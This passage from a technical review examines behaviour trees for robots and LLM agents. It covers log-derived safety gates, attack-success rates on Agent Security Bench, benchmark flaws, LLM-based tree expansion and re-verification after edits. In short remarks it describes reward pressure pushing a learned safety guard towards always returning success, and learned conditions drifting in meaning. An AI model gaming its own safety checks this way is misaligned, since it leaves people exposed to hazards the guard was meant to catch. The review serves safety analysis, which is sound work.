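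Engineers could still prove how a gate behaves if it is a simple rule, but not if it relies on Llama Guard. For example, they could prove that a function rejects every write outside the agent's working folder, whatever the language model proposes. The proof would depend on the sandbox reporting the path correctly and on every write going through the gate.

Gates for individual nodes made little measurable difference in the experiments. With the repaired tree and global gates alone, 2 of 500 SWE-bench runs had a violation, and adding node gates reduced this to 1. On WebArena, the number fell from 3 to 2 of 812 runs. Differences of a single run could easily be chance. Li and colleagues point out that the low numbers also depend on what the monitors flag as a violation. Rates were higher under deliberate attack. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, the share of successful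 attacks fell from 64.4 per cent to 13.1 per cent with global gates and to 7.0 per cent with the repaired tree.

Li and colleagues name two further limits. If the software cuts the logs in the wrong places or confuses two kinds of step, the faulty macros affect both the steering and the placement of the gates. Engineers must also update the structured record and the monitors when new tools are added. Until they do, the gates may block too much or the monitors may miss violations.

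### How strong the evidence is

The choice of logs affects the results in a way that is hard to understand. Li and colleagues built trees from three kinds of logs. One would expect logs from the same benchmark to be the most useful, because they come from the most similar tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the repaired trees achieved the following:

| Source of the logs | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | GPQA |
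|---|---|---|---|
| Other benchmarks | 73.6% | 66.9% | 87.3% |
| Same benchmark, but other repositories, websites or scientific fields | 68.8% | 59.1% | 86.8% |
| Same benchmark, other tasks | 63.1% | 65.1% | 63.0% |

Trees built from other benchmarks' logs scored best in all three cases, and on GPQA they beat trees built from GPQA's own logs by 24 points. Li and colleagues do not explain this. The other benchmarks may have supplied more logs, but that can't explain the gap between the last two rows for GPQA, because both of those trees come from GPQA logs. Withholding a whole field of science should make the test harder than withholding individual questions.

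Even the agent without a tree scored differently on GPQA in the three set-ups, at 58.7, 57.1 and 53.5 per cent. It uses no logs, so its scores should differ only by random variation, and Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of just 0.9 points between repeated runs. Some other part of the set-up may have changed, or one of the figures may be wrong.

The 97.9 per cent on covered GPQA questions is also hard to explain. The agent couldn't browse the web, and a tree built from logs of other benchmarks should contain general procedures, not facts about chemistry or physics. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more orderly sequence of steps, such as deriving a quantity, computing it and matching it to an answer. If so, GPT-4o already contained the knowledge needed to answer nearly all of these questions, but got two in five wrong because its steps were poorly ordered.

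It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, the first tree raised the score of the agent with global gates by 11.4 points, and the repairs raised it by a further 23.4. The diagnoses that determine where the tree changes come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues stopped the software from borrowing steps from similar successful runs, the agent still solved 69.8 per cent of the problems. The repaired tree may therefore contain a good deal of Gemini's own judgement. The researchers did not test Gemini as the agent, so their results don't show how close the tree brings GPT-4o to Gemini's performance.

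SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests or descriptions. One problem involves changing a diagram tool, and its tests fail unless the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. OpenAI considers such problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. If the repaired tree solved none of the 82, its 368 successes would be 88 per cent of the other 418 problems. That would be remarkable for a model from 2024, since the best score of any model was still 74.9 per cent about six months before the audit.

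OpenAI also found that three newer models from different companies could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions from memory. It did not test GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. The flawed tests and any memorised solutions affect GPT-4o both with and without a tree, so they cast more doubt on the scores themselves than on the difference between them. But even with SWE-bench logs kept out of the tree, Gemini could still have been trained on the problems, and its repairs may reflect them.

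It is also unclear whether newer models would benefit. By February 2026, the best models solved 80.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. In a later post, OpenAI reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A tree that keeps GPT-4o on track may be less useful to a model that seldom goes off track, and could even make it perform worse by restricting it to steps that worked for older agents. Lower costs might still justify the tree, since it cut tokens per run by about 40 per cent.

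Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. In *DS-GBT*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chian and Zhai (2026) compare a static gated tree inspired by *Traversal-as-Policy* with their own system, in which a language model writes and revises the tree during the task. They test both on package delivery in a simulated city they built, with three levels of disturbance such as sudden obstacles, heavier traffic and sensor noise.

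| Level of disturbance | Success, static gated tree | Violations, static gated tree | Success, tree revised during the task | Violations, tree revised during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76.1% | 0.8% | 77.5% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 68.9% | 1.5% | 73.0% | 0.6% |
| High | 55.3% | 3.2% | 69.5% | 1.1% |

With few disturbances, the static tree was almost as successful as the revised one. With many, its success rate fell by 21 points and its violations quadrupled, as one would expect if its steps and gates reflect only what happened in the logs. But the people who designed the comparison wanted to promote the system it favours. They also describe the static tree as made from a limited set of safe demonstrations or expert logs, whereas Li and colleagues derive their node gates from unsafe runs. A tree made only from safe runs would have had no such material for its gates.

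## Recognising an unseen situation and extending the tree

In Chian and Zhai's simulated city, a tree that a language model revised during the task coped better with heavy disturbances than a static one. Engineers can also let the robot stop and ask a person, use a planner to add branches when an action fails, or use learning to improve the leaves without changing the branches. The robot must detect that something is wrong before it asks for help or adds a branch, and any change to the tree can invalidate part of what engineers have proved about it.

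### Asking a person

In *Interactively learning behavior trees from imperfect human demonstrations* (2023), Scherf, Schmidt and colleagues taught a Franka Panda robot arm to throw an empty drink carton into a bin. If the lid was on the bin, the robot had to put it aside first. In a pilot study at the Technical University of Darmstadt, 22 people demonstrated the task three times each in front of a camera. The researchers told them to vary their demonstrations but not how.

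Nine of the 22 people changed how they grasped or released the carton, and seven changed the path of their hand. Five said they had not deliberately varied anything. Only four included the lid, so a tree learned from anyone else's recordings would have no action for a covered bin. Some people moved the carton by less than 10 centimetres between recordings. Ten said they had moved the way they expected a robot to move, rather than as they normally would.

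The software turns such recordings into conditions by measuring six distances: between hand and carton, hand and lid, thumb and index finger, lid and bin, and carton and bin both horizontally and vertically. For each action, it stores the range recorded for each distance. An action's precondition contains all six ranges, while its postcondition contains only those for the distances that the action changes. The software then connects the actions by backward chaining.

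A value outside its range counts as an unseen state or a failed action. The robot then pauses, and a tablet shows which actions it wants to carry out next. The person's answer determines the repair:

- If the person confirms the plan, the software widens the precondition. Suppose that the carton was 40 to 50 centimetres from the bin in the recordings and is now 60 centimetres away. The new upper limit is 10 per cent above the current value, or 66 centimetres.
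- If the person names a different action, the software concludes that it learned a postcondition wrongly, and changes it so that the tick would have reached the named action.
- If none of the known actions helps, the person demonstrates the missing steps, and backward chaining inserts them before the condition that failed.

The robot asks about states that it has reached itself, as DAgger does, but it asks during use and changes only the condition concerned.

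Scherf and colleagues tested the system with 20 new participants. For ten of them, the software that recognises actions in the video mislabelled at least one recording, and the system could not build a tree from it, so the robot used a ready-made tree instead. Even with labels added by hand, the system would have built a tree for only 14 of the 20. For the other six, the software did not recognise the finger distance as an effect of grasping or releasing.

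Each of the 20 participants helped the robot complete the task twice. The trees learned from participants' own recordings needed an average of 4.67 changes to preconditions and 1.89 to postconditions in the first run, and 1.78 and 0.11 in the second. Most of the changes in the first run dealt with differences between a hand and a gripper. For example, the robot approached the carton from higher up than people's hands had, which violated a precondition in seven cases. The drop in changes therefore shows that people could correct badly fitted ranges, but it provides little evidence about situations that call for a new action. The researchers used a worked example to show how to add a branch for the lid, but did not test this with participants.

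de Lange (2022), in *Incremental Adaptation of Behaviour Trees for Applications in Learning from Demonstration Frameworks*, did have people extend a tree. They built one for a simulated robot that picks up and places an object, then adapted it to a new variant of the task by choosing from the robot's skills in a text menu.

A person who misunderstands the question may answer it wrongly. One participant in Darmstadt confused moving to the carton with moving to the bin, which caused five of the six failures of one precondition in the second run. Even when an answer is correct, the tree applies it to situations the person has not seen. In the example above, somebody approved a carton at 60 centimetres, and the tree will now accept one anywhere between 40 and 66.

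### What the detector misses

As with the telephone, no feature distinguishes a full milk carton from the empty one. In the same place, both would give the same six distances, so the robot would throw the full carton away without asking. It also would not detect that the bin was full unless the carton came to rest outside the expected range.

Checking each distance separately also misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the carton is close to the bin and the lid is far away in one recording, and the reverse is true in another. A state with both close to the bin passes every check, although nobody has shown the robot how to reach the carton with the lid nearby. The same rule can also accept distances that appear in no recording. If the carton was 20 centimetres away in one recording and 60 in another, every distance in between counts as familiar.

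A learned detector could compare whole states instead of single values. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a behaviour tree for defending a computer network, in which some nodes contain learned components and a condition checks that the system is still within its training distribution. Such a condition can catch unusual combinations of its inputs, but it can't detect a fact missing from those inputs, and it may flag unusual states that are harmless.

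### Adding branches with a planner and a language model

Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, use failed actions to detect unseen situations. Their system, BETR-XP-LLM, builds a tree by backward chaining from a goal, using a library of skills. When a skill fails in simulation or on the robot, a language model receives the error message, a description of the scene and a list of possible conditions. The model picks the condition that the failed skill was missing, and the planner finds a way to make it true.

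In one example, the robot has to put a blue cube on a green one. The tree, slightly simplified, is

```
Fallback
├── BlueOnGreen?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── HoldingBlue?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── HandEmpty?
    │       └── GraspBlue
    └── PlaceBlueOnGreen
```

A red cube is lying on top of the blue one, so GraspBlue fails with the message that the software found no collision-free path. The message doesn't mention the red cube. From the scene description, the language model infers that nothing may be on the blue cube when the robot grasps it. The planner puts this condition first and adds an action that achieves it, which is to grasp the red cube. But then the robot's hand is no longer empty, so HandEmpty? fails, and the planner adds an action for that as well:

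```
Fallback
├── BlueOnGreen?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── HoldingBlue?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── Fallback
    │       │   ├── NothingOnBlue?
    │       │   └── Sequence
    │       │       ├── HandEmpty?
    │       │       └── GraspRed
    │       ├── Fallback
    │       │   ├── HandEmpty?
    │       │   └── PutRedDown
    │       └── GraspBlue
    └── PlaceBlueOnGreen
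```

The new branches are permanent, so the robot doesn't need the language model the next time something lies on the blue cube. Styrud and colleagues argue that this makes the method easier to check than a system that queries a model at every step, because engineers can inspect the changed tree before the robot uses it. Formal verification is optional in their system, but they suggest making it mandatory where safety depends on the tree.

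They tested the method on ten scenarios, including an upside-down cup, a closed centrifuge and a locked cupboard, and the language model (GPT-4) found the missing conditions in all ten runs of each. The scenarios involved at most a few dozen objects and conditions, and the library always contained the skill needed to solve the problem. The table-clearing robot with a full bin could therefore learn to empty the bin first only if somebody had already programmed that action.

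The method also depends on the robot reporting an error. A robot that wrongly throws away a telephone reports success, so the language model is never queried. A correct condition also doesn't help if the robot can't perceive whether it holds. In the real-robot experiments, both the object detector and GPT-4 tended to identify stacked cubes as one multicoloured block, which would make the condition NothingOnBlue? unreliable. GPT-4 could distinguish the cubes when its instructions also mentioned the task.

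The language model can also fill in missing numbers. Over ten runs, it proposed an average grip force of 5.3 newtons for an egg and 37.2 newtons for a hammer. Styrud and colleagues consider both values reasonable, but a proof about the order of the branches does not depend on the grip force, so it would still hold if the force were high enough to crush the egg.

*From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) combines a generated tree with a way out. A language model writes the tree, each physical action has its own neural network trained by imitation, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether the action worked. The basic pattern is

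```
Fallback
├── Retry up to 3 times
│   └── Sequence
│       ├── Action
│       └── Worked?
└── InformStaff
```

If an attempt fails by chance three times in ten, three attempts in a row fail in only 2.7 per cent of cases. Repetition does not help if a new obstacle makes every attempt fail, but the tree then calls a person without needing to identify the obstacle. A check on whether the item is in the bin could also catch a cup that has slid off a full bin, but not the telephone, which did end up in the bin.

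### Learning inside a fixed tree

A robot can learn better movements while the tree's branches stay fixed. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026), a simulated warehouse robot has to fetch items while avoiding a forklift. Engineers wrote the tree and its conditions, and the robot learns the controllers for moving, grasping and placing by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward).

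A controller trained only for its own step can undo an earlier one. If the controller for moving is rewarded only for getting closer to the destination, it isn't penalised for dropping the item. When it drops the item, the tree correctly switches back to grasping, and the robot can alternate between grasping and moving for a long time.

To prevent this, Rietz and colleagues use a theorem about when a tree is certain to finish. Number the actions in the order in which the task should progress, from 1 to *n*. Let Ω*ᵢ* be the set of states in which the tree runs action *i*, and *S*₀ the states in which the whole task is done. The allowed region for action *i* is

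*C*ᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ωₙ ∪ *S*₀

If no action ever leaves its allowed region, and each action leaves its own set Ω*ᵢ* within a fixed time, the tree reaches Success in finite time. For one cup on the table, the order is PickItem, OpenBin, DropInBin. OpenBin may lead to a state where the robot drops the cup into the bin, but it must not lead back to a state where the robot has to pick the cup up. OpenBin would break this rule if it put the cup down to lift the lid by hand. The robot could still finish by picking the cup up again while the lid was open, but if the lid shut during each new grasp, it would repeat the same steps forever.

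During training, the software estimates which movements could take the robot out of the allowed region and blocks them. The final test consisted of 1,000 random episodes in a new arrangement of the warehouse, with tasks similar to those in training:

| Training of the controllers | Success | Episodes in which the robot lost the item | Episodes in which the robot got too close to the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
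| No constraints | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraints in training, constraints added afterwards | 44% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalties for undoing progress | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Constraints in training | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the constraints only after training almost eliminated dropped items but lowered the success rate, because the controllers had learned to rely on movements that the constraints blocked. Training with the constraints in place solved that problem, but the robot still broke the safety condition in about one episode in five. The theorem guarantees progress only if every action stays in its allowed region, and here a neural network estimates whether it will. The test used a new arrangement of familiar objects, so it does not show how the robot would respond to an item it can't grip.

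Moon and Cohen keep the tree and its actions fixed and learn the conditions. Each condition is a plain-language question about an image, such as whether the target object is directly in front of the agent. A large vision-language model can answer these questions, but it is slow and expensive to run at every tick. Their method, CERL, instead trains a small network to answer them, first using a limited number of the large model's answers and then using rewards for completing the task.

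Training on rewards alone could change what a condition means. If moving forward is often rewarded, the network might learn to answer that the object is in front whenever moving forward is useful. A reader would not see this change, because the tree would look the same. To counteract this, CERL penalises departures from the large model's answers throughout training. In seven tasks with cards, frozen lakes and small grid worlds, it did better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone and still agreed closely with the large model.

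Even with close agreement, the tree can select many wrong actions, because one tick may check several conditions. If each answer is right 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, four answers will all be right about 89 per cent of the time. Agreement in familiar tasks also doesn't show how the network will answer questions about images unlike those it was trained on. Moon and Cohen assume that the tree selects exactly one action at every step, with no dead ends. Such a tree can't return Failure to indicate that nothing fits, so its designers would have to include asking for help as an ordinary action.

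Behaviour trees can also help train a policy that isn't a tree. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) study KEEP, a neural network that defends a simulated company network. They give the simulated attacker two new abilities, flooding machines with traffic and breaking in by a method that the defender's monitoring detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95. A fixed behaviour tree divides an attack into stages and rewards the attacker for each. The attacker learns to use its new abilities, and KEEP then trains against it.

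Before this retraining, the learned attacker disrupted the company's critical service in 63 per cent of time steps, and afterwards it never did. When the attacker had only the stealthier break-in method, its success fell from 71 to 8 per cent. KEEP did slightly worse than before against the two original attackers, although neither disrupted the service. Because the test used the same learned attackers as the retraining, it shows that KEEP can adapt to a new ability after somebody has described and simulated it, but not how KEEP would cope with another new ability.

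Another defender, which had won a competition in this simulation, stopped both original attackers completely. A newly trained attacker with no new abilities succeeded against it in 66 per cent of time steps. This attacker used only actions that the defender had already been exposed to, but combined them in a new way.

### A guard in front of the task

Learning is easier to control if a fixed part of the tree guards the part that changes. The simplest such guard is Sequence(Safe?, Task), where Task can be a single action or a large subtree. Whatever Task contains, it receives a tick only if Safe? has just succeeded, so engineers can retrain a controller or add branches inside Task without proving this again. Li and colleagues' gates apply the same idea to single tool calls.

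As a guard, Safe? protects Task only if Safe? is accurate and Task stops when it no longer receives ticks. The tree's structure guarantees neither. The guard also needs a plain sequence, because a sequence with memory may skip Safe? while Task is running. If learning can change Safe?, rewards may push it towards returning success, so engineers should keep the guard out of that training.

The guard also covers only the hazards that Safe? tests for. In the warehouse, that hazard is the forklift. A robot that stays well away from it can still drive over a cable or knock over a ladder while Safe? succeeds at every tick.

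The guard "Safe?" must also fail early enough for the robot to avoid harm. If a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a forklift approaching at 2 metres per second, and the tree ticks every 0.2 seconds, the robot may cover 0.3 metres before the next check. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another second and 0.75 metres. The forklift covers 2.4 metres in those 1.2 seconds, so the guard needs a distance threshold of at least 3.45 metres for the robot to stop before they meet. If the driver doesn't stop, the forklift could still hit the stationary robot, so the tree may also need an action that moves the robot out of the aisle.

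Rietz and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with a slope that leads into an unsafe area. A robot on the slope slides down whatever it does. A guard that checks only whether the robot is in the unsafe area fails after the last chance to avoid it. They therefore calculate whether the robot can still stay safe from a state *x*:

*V*(*x*) = min( *l*(*x*), max*ᵤ* *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) )

Here *l*(*x*) is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows action *u*. On the slope, *l* is still 1, but every action leads to the unsafe area, so *V* is 0. On the flat ground beside it, the robot can stay where it is, so *V* is 1. The software blocks the step onto the slope because that step would take the robot from a state with *V* = 1 to one with *V* = 0.

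In practice, the software learns *V* from recorded movements, and it can learn about the slope only from recordings of a robot sliding down it. In the warehouse, the first estimator needed 5 million recorded steps, a twentieth of the number used to train the controller.

A guard can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In the slope experiment, a controller trained without constraints drove the robot straight towards the goal through the unsafe area. The safety controller took over and drove it out, then the first controller turned it back towards the goal. Each controller worked as intended, but the robot went back and forth without reaching the goal.

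### What engineers must prove again

An edit can change when an action runs even if nobody has touched that action. A node gets a chance to run only in certain states, which Rietz and colleagues call its influence region *I*. The root's region contains all states, and a first child has the same region as its parent. For any other child, the region depends on the sibling *b* immediately to its left:

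- Under a sequence, *I* = *I*_b ∩ *S*_b, the states in which *b* gets a tick and succeeds.
- Under a fallback, *I* = *I*_b ∩ *F*_b, the states in which *b* gets a tick and fails.

Suppose the camera of the table-clearing robot often misses an open lid, and engineers change BinOpen? to accept a lid that looks half open. BinOpen? now succeeds in more states, so OpenBin, its right-hand sibling under a fallback, runs in fewer states and DropInBin runs in more. The edit breaks the rule that DropInBin runs only when the lid is fully open, even though DropInBin itself has not changed.

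Nodes to the left of the edit keep their regions, so a proof about them remains valid if it covers every possible state. If it covers only the states the robot can reach, it may no longer hold, because a new action can take the robot to states it couldn't reach before.

| Edit | What engineers have to check again |
|---|---|
| Wider range in a condition | Rules about the actions to its right, and whether each action still achieves what the next one needs |
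| New branch | Every safety rule for the new actions, and whether they undo earlier steps |
| Retrained controller in an existing action | Whether it still stays in its allowed region and finishes in time |
| Retrained condition | Its accuracy, and every proof that assumes it is accurate |

The Darmstadt software automatically checks after each repair that the conditions of neighbouring actions are still compatible. This keeps the tree executable but does not test a safety rule. Li and colleagues replay old runs after repairing a gated tree, but this tests only the cases in their logs.

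In the cube example, the new branch can only reduce the set of states in which the robot grasps the blue cube, provided that PutRedDown returns Success only when the hand is empty. A rule about when GraspBlue may run therefore still holds after the edit. The engineers still have to check where the robot puts the red cube, because putting it on the green one would block the next step.

Rerunning a model checker on a small tree may take only seconds, but describing the new actions and updating the specification can take much longer. The original specification for the cube task had no reason to mention any object except the blue and green cubes. If the obstacle is a full cup of coffee, a similar new branch will have the robot lift it out of the way. The changed tree can pass every old check, even though none of them requires the robot to keep the cup upright.
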